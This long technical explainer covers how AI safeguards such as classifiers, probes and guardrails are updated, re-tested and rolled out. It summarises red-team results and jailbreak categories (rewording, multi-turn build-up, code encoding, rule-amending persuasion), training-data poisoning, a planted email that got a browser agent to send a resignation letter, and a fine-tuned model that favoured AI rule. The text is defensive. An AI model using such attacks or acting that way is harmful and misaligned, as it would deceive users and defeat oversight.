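Each example used to train the probe has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer before the model has finished it. If two answers open with the same harmless sentence and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the probe towards giving that sentence a 50% probability of harm. To avoid this, the researchers weighted each token's contribution to the training error in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's score at that point, averaged over 16 tokens. Tokens that look harmless to the probe then contribute very little. Training concentrates on tokens where the probe is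 confident of harm, and penalises it heavily when it is wrong.

In deployment, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. In tests, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Red teamers attacked each of the four designs. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

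| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic measured the last design's refusal rate in December 2025 by running the design in shadow mode, on real traffic but without affecting what users received. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% that the researchers found for their own version of the old design, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer requests. The clearest gain is the reduction in extra computing, which Anthropic puts at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the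 first generation.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin, since chance can easily shift counts as small as one or two. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### A worked example: biology questions in August 2026

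Developers can use the same process to loosen a safeguard. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, whether the user was trying to understand a blood test or asking about dangerous viruses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company narrowed the block.

Over several weeks, Anthropic staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked the result. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

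Fable 5 now answers many more everyday health questions, helps with coursework and gives clinicians more support. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, Claude Opus 5, because legitimate and dangerous research can look the same. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash.

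If Fable 5 had been passing 1,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, after the update it would pass on about 150 and answer the other 850 itself. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no miss rate for either version in its post, so readers can't tell how many of those 850 requests would be dangerous.

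Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or merely more lenient. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, but it would have let through more of the dangerous requests as well as the harmless ones. Rewriting the rules and retraining ought to work better, because the classifier can learn the boundary from the new examples. Publishing a single percentage would not help an attacker much, though Anthropic has good reason to keep its test questions secret. In 2025 it published such a figure, reporting that 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded.

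### Rapid response from a single example

A new attack often disguises content that the rules already classify as dangerous. The classifier then has to learn to recognize the disguise, perhaps from a single captured example. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this can work.

The researchers call their method jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads the captured jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy to ask for something else. They attempted this 1,000 times for each strategy, added an equal number of harmless requests, and fine-tuned a classifier on the mixture. They then adjusted the threshold so that the system refused no more often on the training data than before.

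To measure the results, the researchers built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark with six kinds of attack. The attacker rewords a request until it gets through, hides it inside another task, persuades the model to amend its own rules, fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, leads up to the request over several turns, or writes it in code. For each attack, the researchers also prepared a variant that the defence would not see in advance, to imitate an attacker changing an old trick to get past a new defence. They ran the tests on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

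Given one example of each attack, the fine-tuned classifier cut the success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. The researchers also had a language model use the same examples to write filters that search for specific text patterns. These filters worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did.

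Generating more examples made attacks much less successful. Across familiar and unseen attacks together, about 12% succeeded when the researchers only repeated the captured example, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full 1,000 attempts. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped, but less consistently.

Some of the generated examples were faulty. One was meant to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build a community warning device from household items. If enough examples like that are labeled "attack" in the training data, the classifier may learn to block harmless requests.

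The 15-fold reduction is the more relevant result for a developer whose attackers adapt, but it is probably optimistic. The researchers chose the variants in advance, and some were only modest changes, such as a longer version of the same prompt. Real attackers could keep trying against the updated classifier until something worked. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the method works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

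The method also works only if the developer can detect a successful jailbreak afterwards and the first few jailbreaks do little harm. It suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer has a chance to step in partway. If a single answer could cause a disaster, the developer needs a safeguard that works the first time.

### A guardrail that retrains itself

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial guardrail from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The guardrail is a classifier that screens requests and answers for customers' AI systems. Since April 2026, a group of AI agents has done most of the work of updating it.

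The updates cover unfamiliar forms of jailbreak and harmful subjects missing from the guardrail's training. Sangfor's staff find new jailbreaks in customers' reports, red-team exercises and public research. New subjects are harder to spot because the requests are in plain language, so the system also searches live traffic for them. It converts each conversation into numbers that represent its meaning, then calculates its average distance from the ten most similar conversations in the training data. It sets aside those unusually far away and groups them by similarity. When a group reaches 30 conversations, a person decides whether it represents a new kind of harm.

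Once a person has confirmed the threat, language models generate roughly 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless half is also about gambling, so the guardrail must learn to distinguish a betting guide from a warning against betting. The system then runs the current guardrail on each example eight times. It keeps every example on which the guardrail is wrong or uncertain, and adds a smaller number of easy ones to preserve what the guardrail already does well.

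In each round, the system trains a fresh model on the examples kept from every round so far. It scores the model by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both misses and false positives. If the model reaches 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one, it qualifies for release. If the score is below 90, the system writes new examples. Otherwise, it runs a round of reinforcement learning.

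An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. From April to June the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language the example-writing models handle badly, and staff took over after two failures. The guardrail's score on false claims about which country owns a territory rose from about 22 to 99 and was still 99 four updates later. Its scores on general safety tests stayed roughly level.

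Sangfor built its main tests from its own traffic, which may favour its product. Its results on three published jailbreak techniques, which it reproduced separately, are better evidence. The latest version scored between 92 and 97 on these. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it does not yet defend against attacks that build up over a conversation.

These results support the 2024 finding that a classifier can learn a new attack from generated variations, although Sangfor starts with at least 30 examples. They also show how much adapting depends on noticing the attack. For comparison, Ming and colleagues ran an earlier guardrail that retrains only when requests look unusual. It did well on several new jailbreaks but scored about 19 on the territorial claims, which looked like ordinary text and so never triggered retraining.

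The National Academies committee's warning about planted training data also applies here. Attackers could try to make the classifier block innocent people or stop recognising some kind of harmful request. Proliferation could turn one planted example into hundreds. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines practical attacks of this kind on the rapid response method.

Sangfor's main protection against poisoning is the person who confirms each threat. The system also trains on newly written examples rather than raw traffic. Ming and colleagues argue that the human check keeps the loop "hard to poison", and it should stop crude attempts. But a reviewer who looks at 30 examples could miss a subtle pattern they share, and the system might then reproduce it in thousands more. Anthropic's classifiers are partly protected because contractors supply their harmless examples, which users can't tamper with.

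### Training the model against an automated attacker

A classifier that looks for dangerous subjects does little against prompt injection, because the same words, such as "Forward this email", can be an ordinary instruction from the user or an attack from a web page. For the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI therefore also trains the model itself to ignore instructions that do not come from the user. After the discovery of attacks like the planted resignation letter, OpenAI used a repeating cycle to produce its December 2025 update.

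The attacker model tests each hidden instruction on a simulated agent. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, and the attacker uses these to revise the instruction, several times if necessary. OpenAI trains the attacker by reinforcement learning because an attack may succeed only after a long series of actions, with little feedback along the way. The trained attacker could lead the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

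OpenAI's own attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which users can't, so it gets better feedback than a criminal would. This should help the company find many weaknesses first, although outsiders may still look where its attacker does not.

OpenAI then retrains the agent on the attacks that work. When it described this process, it had already released the retrained version to all Atlas users. The company can put attacks it observes in real use through the same cycle.

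The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't judge how much safer the agent became. An agent trained against one attacker may do very well against that attacker and much worse against others, as Anthropic's November 2025 browsing safeguards did against stronger attacks. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and it still advises people to use the agent without logging in to their accounts when the task allows it.

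### Choosing between the classifier and the model

If a jailbreak gives access to a well-defined body of dangerous knowledge, retraining the classifier is usually better than retraining the model. In a sample of prompts from Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming programme, about 16% of the attacks worked on a model without safety training and about 14% on one with it. Adding an input classifier to the safety-trained model cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The researchers had also tried fine-tuning a model on successful attacks, but what it learned did not carry over reliably between settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

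Updating a classifier is also less disruptive than retraining the model. The model's weights stay the same, so engineers can focus re-testing on what the new classifier blocks and allows. Retraining a model to resist one attack can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks, which takes much longer to check.

The case for retraining the model is stronger when the same words or actions can be harmless in one context and harmful in another, as with prompt injection and the unwanted behaviour OpenAI saw in its long-running model. A classifier can still help if engineers give it the right context, as Anthropic did with its newest browsing classifier.

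Retraining is sometimes the wrong fix for a safeguard or a model. The fault that let through 128 extra tokens needed a software repair, and disguised answers required a classifier that could read both sides of the conversation. Engineers who start retraining before they know why an attack worked may spend days on a classifier that was working correctly.

A developer can also update the classifier first and save the attacks for the model's next round of training. The two jobs are harder to separate with the newest classifiers, however, because a linear probe reads the activations of one model, and retraining that model changes them. Engineers who update the model will therefore have to check the probe again and probably retrain it.

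## Re-testing after a change, and what re-testing cannot show

A deployed system has many dependencies like the one between a model and its probe, and they determine which old test results still hold after an update. Repeating every test would be safest, but few developers could do that every week. Even passing every test supports a narrower claim than people tend to assume.

### Choosing what to re-test

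After a change, engineers trace which earlier results depended on the changed part and repeat those tests. They then run regression tests built from past failures. Finally, they attack the new version as if they had never seen the product before.

The tracing depends mostly on which part changed:

| Changed part | Earlier results to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Nearly all, including tests of any probe that reads the model's activations |
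| System instructions | Refusals, resistance to hidden instructions, and ordinary tasks |
| Classifier | Missed attacks, false positives, and attacks on the whole system |
| Tools or permissions | Every test of what an attacker could make the agent do |
| Access rules | Tests that assumed a certain kind of user or website |
| Monitoring | Detection rates, and the time staff take to respond to an alarm |
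| Sensor or its software | Everything the model does with that sensor's data |

Suppose a developer retrains the classifier that checks a browsing assistant's actions. Measurements of how well the assistant's underlying model resists hidden instructions by itself still hold, because that model hasn't changed. The success rate of attacks on the whole system and the false positive rate may have changed. If the new classifier is slower, engineers may also have to repeat tests that seem unrelated to security, such as whether the assistant can finish a booking before the page times out.

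Regression tests come from the developer's own history. For OpenAI's browser agent, an obvious one is the planted email that got the agent to send a resignation letter. Replaying that exact email proves little, since the agent may have trained on it, so the test should include versions with different wording and a different harmful action. It should also include a similar but harmless request, such as one from a user who really does want to resign by email. Otherwise an agent could pass by refusing to send any resignation letters.

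Re-testing needs new attacks because the old ones came from searching the old version for weaknesses. The new version may resist all the old attacks and still have weaknesses of its own. Red teamers should therefore get time before release to look for these, rather than only rerunning their saved prompts.

How much re-testing an update needs is a matter of judgement. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says the amount can be expected to depend on the scope of the change. Based on the experience of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, it suggests that later updates will usually need less testing than early ones. It is stricter about systems that are critical to a mission or to safety, especially those that can kill. It calls for an operational test of every substantive update to these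 systems before the new version goes into the field, though the test can take place in a realistic simulation. It also calls for testers, developers and users to share an understanding of how much extra testing each update needs.

Regulators may require further tests regardless of what the engineers conclude. The engineers' conclusion can also be wrong, because the scope of a change to a learned component is hard to judge from the size of the change.

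### Why a small change can have distant effects

In ordinary software, an engineer can usually look up which parts of a program use the part that changed, but there is no equivalent for a neural network. Training on new examples adjusts many weights at once, and the same weights help produce answers on unrelated subjects, so those answers can change unless the engineers also train on examples that preserve them. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the parameters of a learned model generally have no straightforward interpretation, and a large language model may have billions of them. Engineers therefore can't work out from the adjusted weights which behaviours will change.

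*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programming answers that ran as given fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The code itself was not necessarily worse, but any customer's software that ran the answers automatically would have broken. Over the same three months, the older GPT-3.5 got better at the prime number questions.

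OpenAI didn't publish what it had changed between those versions, so the comparison can't show that a small change was responsible. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) made their own change, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without telling the user it is insecure. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were hostile to human interests, including some that favoured AI rule over people. The original model gave no such answers. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same.

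A developer who tested only the coding behaviour in that experiment would have missed the worst result. Developers therefore have reason to run a broad set of quick tests after any change to the weights, even one meant to affect a single subject, and to save slower tests for the areas that the trace identifies.

### What a clean run of tests supports

If a version fails on a fraction *p* of cases and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

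With 299 clean trials, engineers can claim a failure rate under 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a run that clean would happen less than 5% of the time. A claim of "under 0.1%" takes 2,995 clean trials. Each further factor of ten in the claim multiplies the work by ten, and an update to the weights in principle starts the count again:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean trials per update | Trials per year with weekly updates |
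|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under 1% | 299 | 15,548 |
| Failure rate under 0.1% | 2,995 | 155,740 |
| Failure rate under 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,557,712 |

These numbers cover one kind of failure. A developer that wants separate claims for ten kinds of misuse needs ten times as many trials. Software can easily run 155,740 prompts a year, but somebody may have to judge the answers. At two minutes each, judging them would take about 5,200 hours, or roughly three people working full-time for the year. Physical trials are far slower. A team that can fly 20 drone sorties a day needs 15 days to complete 299, and two more weekly updates will be due by then.

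Requiring no failures can also reject good versions. A version with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, will still fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. If the engineers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need 473 trials to support the same claim. If a version fails the test, they can't simply repair the fault and rerun the original 299 cases, because they will have adjusted the system to pass them.

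Bad versions can also pass the test. If every weekly version in a year had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, two or three of the 52 would still, by luck, complete 299 trials without a failure.

Adding up results from successive versions saves work, but it assumes that the versions behave alike, which is what the engineers are trying to find out. If ten weekly versions each complete 300 trials without a failure, the combined 3,000 trials support a claim that the failure rate is under 0.1% only if that assumption holds. Adding results is more reasonable when the update changed only a part that the tests don't involve.

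Another way to reduce the number of trials is to divide the system into parts that fail independently. If two safeguards each miss fewer than one attack in a thousand, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss fewer than one in a million. Confirming that combined rate directly would take about three million trials without a miss, compared with about 6,000 for testing the two separately. But the chip company NVIDIA, which makes systems for self-driving cars, told the National Academies committee that separate neural networks can fail for the same reason, so engineers can't just multiply their failure rates. NVIDIA prefers to pair a network with software that follows fixed rules, and to have a third component choose between them.

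An update can make a model and its classifier more likely to fail together, even if each does as well or better in its own tests. For example, if engineers retrain both on the same set of generated attacks, both may learn to recognise the style of those examples and miss the same unfamiliar attack. Engineers therefore also need some trials of the two running together.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

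Engineers often need to know first whether the new version is worse than the old one. They can find out with fewer trials if they run both versions on the same cases.

Suppose the old version fails on 5% of cases, and engineers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% at the usual 5% significance level. If they test each version on its own random sample, they need about 8,200 cases per version. Many of those cases are needed only because one sample may happen to contain harder cases than the other. Testing both versions on the same cases removes that difference. If the two versions give different results on 2% of cases, about 1,600 shared cases are enough.

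Only the cases where the old and new versions get different results provide evidence about the change. Among 1,600 cases, the new version might fail 24 that the old one passed and pass 8 that the old one failed. If the update had made no overall difference, each of these disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would happen less than 1% of the time. Engineers can also read all 32 cases, which may show them what went wrong.

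The saving is smaller if the two versions often give different answers. The same version of a language model can also answer a question differently from one run to the next. Engineers can measure this variation by running the old version twice on the same questions. If its two runs differ as often as the old and new versions do, many of the apparent regressions are probably noise.

Even small differences matter when a safeguard has many users. At 10 million harmless requests a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in false positives means 10,000 more are wrongly blocked. In a sample of 5,000 requests, the same rise would add about five, which is easy to mistake for chance. Sharma and colleagues couldn't distinguish a 0.38-point rise from chance, but at 10 million requests a day it would mean 38,000 more wrongly blocked requests.

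Shadow mode makes it practical to detect such small changes. If the old and new classifiers disagree on 0.2% of harmless requests, engineers need about 16,000 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point rise. The service in this example receives that many in a little over two minutes, and staff would need to read only about 32 disagreements to check which classifier was right. They should still collect traffic for longer, because people ask different things at night and at weekends.

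However, comparing each update only with the previous version can hide a slow decline. If a developer lets each weekly update lose up to one point on a safety test, a safeguard that starts at 95 can fall to 43 in a year without any update breaking the rule. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each update with a fixed earlier version. Comparison also can't reveal a weakness that both versions share, because they will give the same results on the cases that expose it.

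### Attackers choose their own cases

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. This is a fair assumption for a sample of ordinary traffic, but attackers look for the cases that fail. Even if a classifier's true failure rate on a developer's jailbreak tests were 0.1%, an attacker who found one of the failures would use it for every request, and the classifier would fail on close to 100% of that attacker's requests.

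Jailbreak tests also tend to contain fewer independent trials than prompts. Suppose a developer generates 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 known strategies, and the system blocks them all. If the rewordings of a strategy mostly succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. The 95% upper bound on the share of strategies that would succeed is then about 10%, and it applies only to strategies similar to the 30 tested.

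Ordinary tests can miss some attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle. The National Academies committee calls testing for every possible trigger "intractable". It suggests that testers plant a backdoor, trigger it, and check whether the system's monitoring detects the drop in performance. This tests the monitoring but doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors. An update that retrains the model on data from the field gives an adversary another chance to insert one, so a clean result from before the update is little evidence that the updated model is clean.

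The committee therefore wants independent red teams to be an integral part of testing, and to presume that an attack will come at every stage of a system's life. Red teaming is better than random sampling at finding the failures an attacker would exploit. But because red teamers choose their attacks deliberately, their success rate is not an estimate of how often attacks will succeed in use.

### Test sets that stop measuring

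A test set can also lose its value without an attacker, because engineers use the results to decide what to change. Suppose they train 20 versions of a classifier, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and try each on the same 1,000 cases. The average version will fail about 10 times, but the best will probably fail only about five. If the engineers choose that version and report its score, they will claim a failure rate of 0.5%, although it is no better than the others. On 1,000 new cases, it would fail about 10 times.

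An engineer who rewrites the instructions every time the score drops gradually fits the system to the test cases, even if nobody trains on them. Faster tools make this easier. The National Academies committee reports that one company that worked on Project Maven cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. The company used withheld data, which protects against training on the answers. But a developer who can check a score several times a day has many more chances to tune a model to that data than one who waits months for a result.

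The usual protection is to keep separate sets for training, tuning and the final decision, and to keep the final set away from the people who build the system. Testers can also tell the builders whether a version passed and nothing more. Once engineers have used a case from the final set to repair a fault, it belongs in the regression tests, where it can still show whether an old problem has come back.

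Replacing the final set with 2,995 new cases for every weekly update would take more than 155,000 cases a year. Language models can write them, but if the same model also wrote the training examples, the new cases may have the same gaps. Samples of recent traffic avoid this problem when measuring false positives, but they are less useful for measuring missed attacks, because successful attacks are rare and hard to recognise.

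### Too many combinations

Even a fresh, representative test covers only some of the ways a system can run. A system with 20 on/off settings has 1,048,576 possible configurations. Testing each one 299 times would take more than 313 million trials for a single version of the model.

Engineers can reduce this number if they assume that most faults involve only one or two settings. Eight carefully chosen configurations are enough to test every pair of those 20 settings in all four combinations. These tests would catch a fault that appears whenever a certain tool is on and a certain confirmation prompt is off. They could easily miss a fault that also requires the user to write in Finnish. No list of settings covers everything a user might write or a web page might contain.

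The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025, which is meant for the government's own testers, acknowledges this limit. It says that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components" because models are complex, have many parameters, and produce unpredictable outputs that are sensitive to small changes in input. It adds that their behaviour depends on their training data in complicated ways and that configurations change rapidly, all of which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests.

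The guidebook's main remedies are to involve testers from the start of development, to write requirements that testers can check, and to supplement trials with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design has a certain property. NVIDIA, however, told the National Academies committee that no known formal method can demonstrate that an AI system is correct. Both positions can be right if engineers apply the proofs to the simpler parts of a system. They may be able to prove that an agent can't send data to an address missing from an approved list, even though they can't prove that its model will always recognise an attack. Such a proof still holds after a model update, as long as the update doesn't change the list or the code that enforces it.

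According to the 2023 National Academies study, deployed models will certainly meet conditions missing from their training data, and they can't reliably detect when this has happened. The study also concludes that the Air Force can't test for every possible cyber breach. It therefore recommends that fielded systems carry instruments that record how they perform, so that testing continues in use. It also recommends justified confidence, which rises or falls with the evidence and applies to a particular task, instead of a simple yes or no about whether to trust a system.

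### The Pentagon's dispute over testing and speed

The American military is trying to update its software much faster, but Schmidt and Guertin (2025) think testing can't keep up. In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, they warn that the forces risk getting new tools that fail when they matter most. Both used to direct the military's main test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

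*The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by the Defense Science Board, a group of Pentagon advisers, which found that the gap between fielding and testing was widening. It also describes an experiment in Project Overmatch, in which the Navy sent out a new capability quickly over the air but then needed a long time to check that it worked with other systems at scale. If a drone depends on a satellite, a command centre and other drones, and each receives its own updates, testing the drone alone shows little about whether the group will work.

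They argue that too little testing can even slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they don't know. This is plausible, but the argument is based on reasoning about how soldiers behave, not on a comparison of programmes.

Schmidt and Guertin propose remedies that resemble the practice of software companies. Every change to the code would trigger automatic regression tests and security scans. Troops would try each update in a controlled trial, much like a canary release, and commanders could quickly reverse the update. The Pentagon would link its simulators so that testers could run thousands of virtual missions and compare the results with live data. Testers could also count evidence from a system's development towards the operational test instead of gathering it again. Schmidt and Guertin want to keep an independent office in charge, and they want Congress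 to require enough time for operational tests even if this delays a system's first use.

Some of these remedies will take years. Schmidt and Guertin acknowledge that the advanced automation needed for realistic tests is still at the prototype stage, and a simulator must itself be tested. They give the example of the F-35 fighter's simulator, whose builders abandoned their first design and started again. The simulator eventually worked well, but by then the manufacturer had produced more than 1,000 aircraft, and faults found in the late tests cost more to fix.

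The dispute became sharper in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganised the test office and set its staff at 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Schmidt and Guertin, who once led the office and have an interest in it, say the order cut its resources by 80%. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, so the cut doesn't reduce the number of test flights by the same proportion. It mainly reduces the number of people outside a programme who can examine its test plan and object that it is too easy.

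Schmidt and Guertin report that Pentagon leaders reply that a smaller workforce will force testers to innovate. Others had argued before the cuts that slow testing was dangerous. The National Academies committee warned that treating AI like hardware would cause unnecessary delays. One of its speakers described an AI component that was ready for a quick test but had to wait because flight testing of the aircraft around it was delayed. The committee didn't want AI tests "held hostage" in this way, and thought testers could do much of the work before the aircraft was ready. It also favoured fielding systems to learn from them, provided a qualified team had tested them first. But the committee preferred to err on the side of caution until the Air Force had more experience.

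Guertin had also called for faster testing while still in office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accelerate Weapons Testing Or … Fail?* (2023) reports his warning that the United States would otherwise fail to stay ahead of China. CNAS (2025) suggests that relaxing the safety rules for the tests themselves could save time. A crash during a test of an uncrewed aircraft can be expensive, but it doesn't put a pilot's life at risk, so rules written for crewed aircraft may be stricter than these tests need.

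In wartime there may be no time to send an update back to a central test site. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, who suggests that specially qualified people in combat units could test it there. This would be quick, and the testers would know the local conditions. But they would work under the commander who needed the update, so they would face the kind of pressure that an independent office is meant to resist.

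*Test Design Policies and Practices*, a presentation by a military director of test design (Beyrodt, 2023), calls continuous operational testing of systems with AI "not executable". It places regression tests in the follow-on testing that comes after a system's first operational test. This is partly compatible with Schmidt and Guertin's plan, because software can run automatic checks on every update while exercises with real troops remain occasional. The automatic checks would still leave out much of what makes an operational test useful, such as tired operators and an opposing team that is trying to win.

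How much testing an urgent update needs depends partly on how badly the current version is doing. Suppose an enemy's new jamming makes drones fail on half their missions, and an update completes 30 realistic sorties without a failure. The rule of three puts its failure rate below about 10%, so it is very probably better than the current version. The team that flies 20 sorties a day can learn this in a day and a half. If the current version fails on only 1% of missions, the same 30 sorties can't show whether the update is an improvement. In either case, 30 sorties are far too few to rule out a rare but much worse failure, such as an attack on friendly troops. An update that could affect how the drone chooses its targets would need separate, longer tests, even while the jamming continued.

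## Releasing an update in stages, rolling it back and tracking versions

A drone team may get 30 sorties to judge an update, but a hosted service with 10 million requests a day gets 30 requests in about a quarter of a second. Developers of hosted systems can therefore keep testing an update after their own tests by gradually sending it more real traffic. This gives them evidence that no test set provides and limits the harm if the update is bad. However, it takes time, and if the update closes a security hole, attackers can keep exploiting the hole wherever the update hasn't yet been released.

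### From shadow mode to full release

A staged release usually begins in shadow mode, where the new version runs but users still get the old version's answers. In the canary release that follows, a small share of users gets the new version, and engineers compare its results with the old version's. The share then rises in steps, perhaps to 10%, 50% and then 100%, with a pause at each step. If something goes wrong, engineers roll back to the previous version.

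Shadow mode can't harm users, but it becomes less realistic as a conversation goes on. The user's second message responds to the old version's answer, so by the fifth message the new version is reading a conversation that it might never have had. An agent in shadow mode also must not act, or both versions would send the same email. Shadow mode therefore suits classifiers best, because a classifier only judges text that already exists. It doesn't show how attackers will react to a new safeguard, because the safeguard isn't blocking them yet.

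A canary release avoids these problems by giving the update to only some users. Engineers should choose the accounts at random, because the staff and volunteers who often get updates first don't behave like ordinary customers. They should also keep each account on one version, so that the assistant doesn't change halfway through a task.

### Uber's procedure for updating a guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber releases updates to a classifier that guards its customer-facing agents. The classifier compares each request and reply with a written policy on what that agent is for. For example, a ride-booking assistant shouldn't give medical advice, even if the question is innocent. The agents share one classifier, but each has its own policy, and most updates change a policy without changing the classifier's weights.

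Uber's engineers never edit a policy that is in use. They copy it and change the copy, sometimes using suggestions from software that groups past errors. This software can't approve its own suggestions. The changed copy then has to pass tests on three pools of cases:

- The golden pool contains clear-cut cases that the guardrail must keep getting right.
- The adversarial pool contains jailbreaks, prompt injections and difficult borderline cases.
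- The production pool is a sample of live traffic.

The engineers set thresholds in advance for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, and the new policy has to meet them on all three pools. On a benchmark that Pal and colleagues built, the best policy was a refined list of permitted requests. Adding a list of forbidden requests raised the share of attacks caught from 97.0% to 99.2%, which would have looked like an improvement in tests on attacks alone, but it also raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%.

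Uber keeps the examples that prompted an update separate from those used to judge it. It puts near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign in the same set. It also limits how many examples come from one source, so that a single persistent attacker can't dominate the production pool.

A policy that passes goes to a human reviewer, and then runs in shadow mode on sampled traffic. Engineers investigate cases where the old and new policies disagree, but Pal and colleagues warn against assuming that the old policy was right, because that would count every correction the new policy makes as an error. For unlabelled traffic, Uber also asks a stronger model for a verdict without showing it the guardrail's decision. It then gets an independent ruling on the disagreements and on a sample of the agreements, because both models may be wrong.

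Uber next lets the new policy block real messages in a limited rollout, then activates it fully. Every stage uses the same frozen copy, or snapshot, so Uber releases exactly what it tested. If a regression appears, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot. It can do this without reinstalling the model because the servers read the policy as data.

Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should block. Their description of the procedure gives no figures for the thresholds, the size of the limited rollout or the number of rollbacks, so it is better evidence that a company can run such a procedure than that the procedure catches bad updates. The guardrail also doesn't inspect what an agent does between the request and the reply, so a successful rollout leaves those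 actions untested.

### What a canary can see

If a system handles 10 million requests a day, a canary release that receives 1% of traffic will handle 100,000 of them. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 will appear in the canary about ten times a day. Misuse that occurs once in 10 million requests will appear there about once every hundred days, but about once a day after full release.

| How often the problem occurs | Expected per day in the canary | Wait for a 95% chance of at least one | Expected per day after full release |
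|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 requests | 10 | 7 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 30 days | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 300 days | 1 |

These waits are correct only if someone recognises the problem every time it occurs. If monitoring catches only half the cases, the waits double. Misuse also tends to be concentrated in a few accounts. If someone with a working jailbreak has one account, there is a 99% chance that it isn't in the canary. So although a canary release is good at finding crashes, slow answers and false positives, it can't replace red teaming for testing whether a safeguard resists attack.

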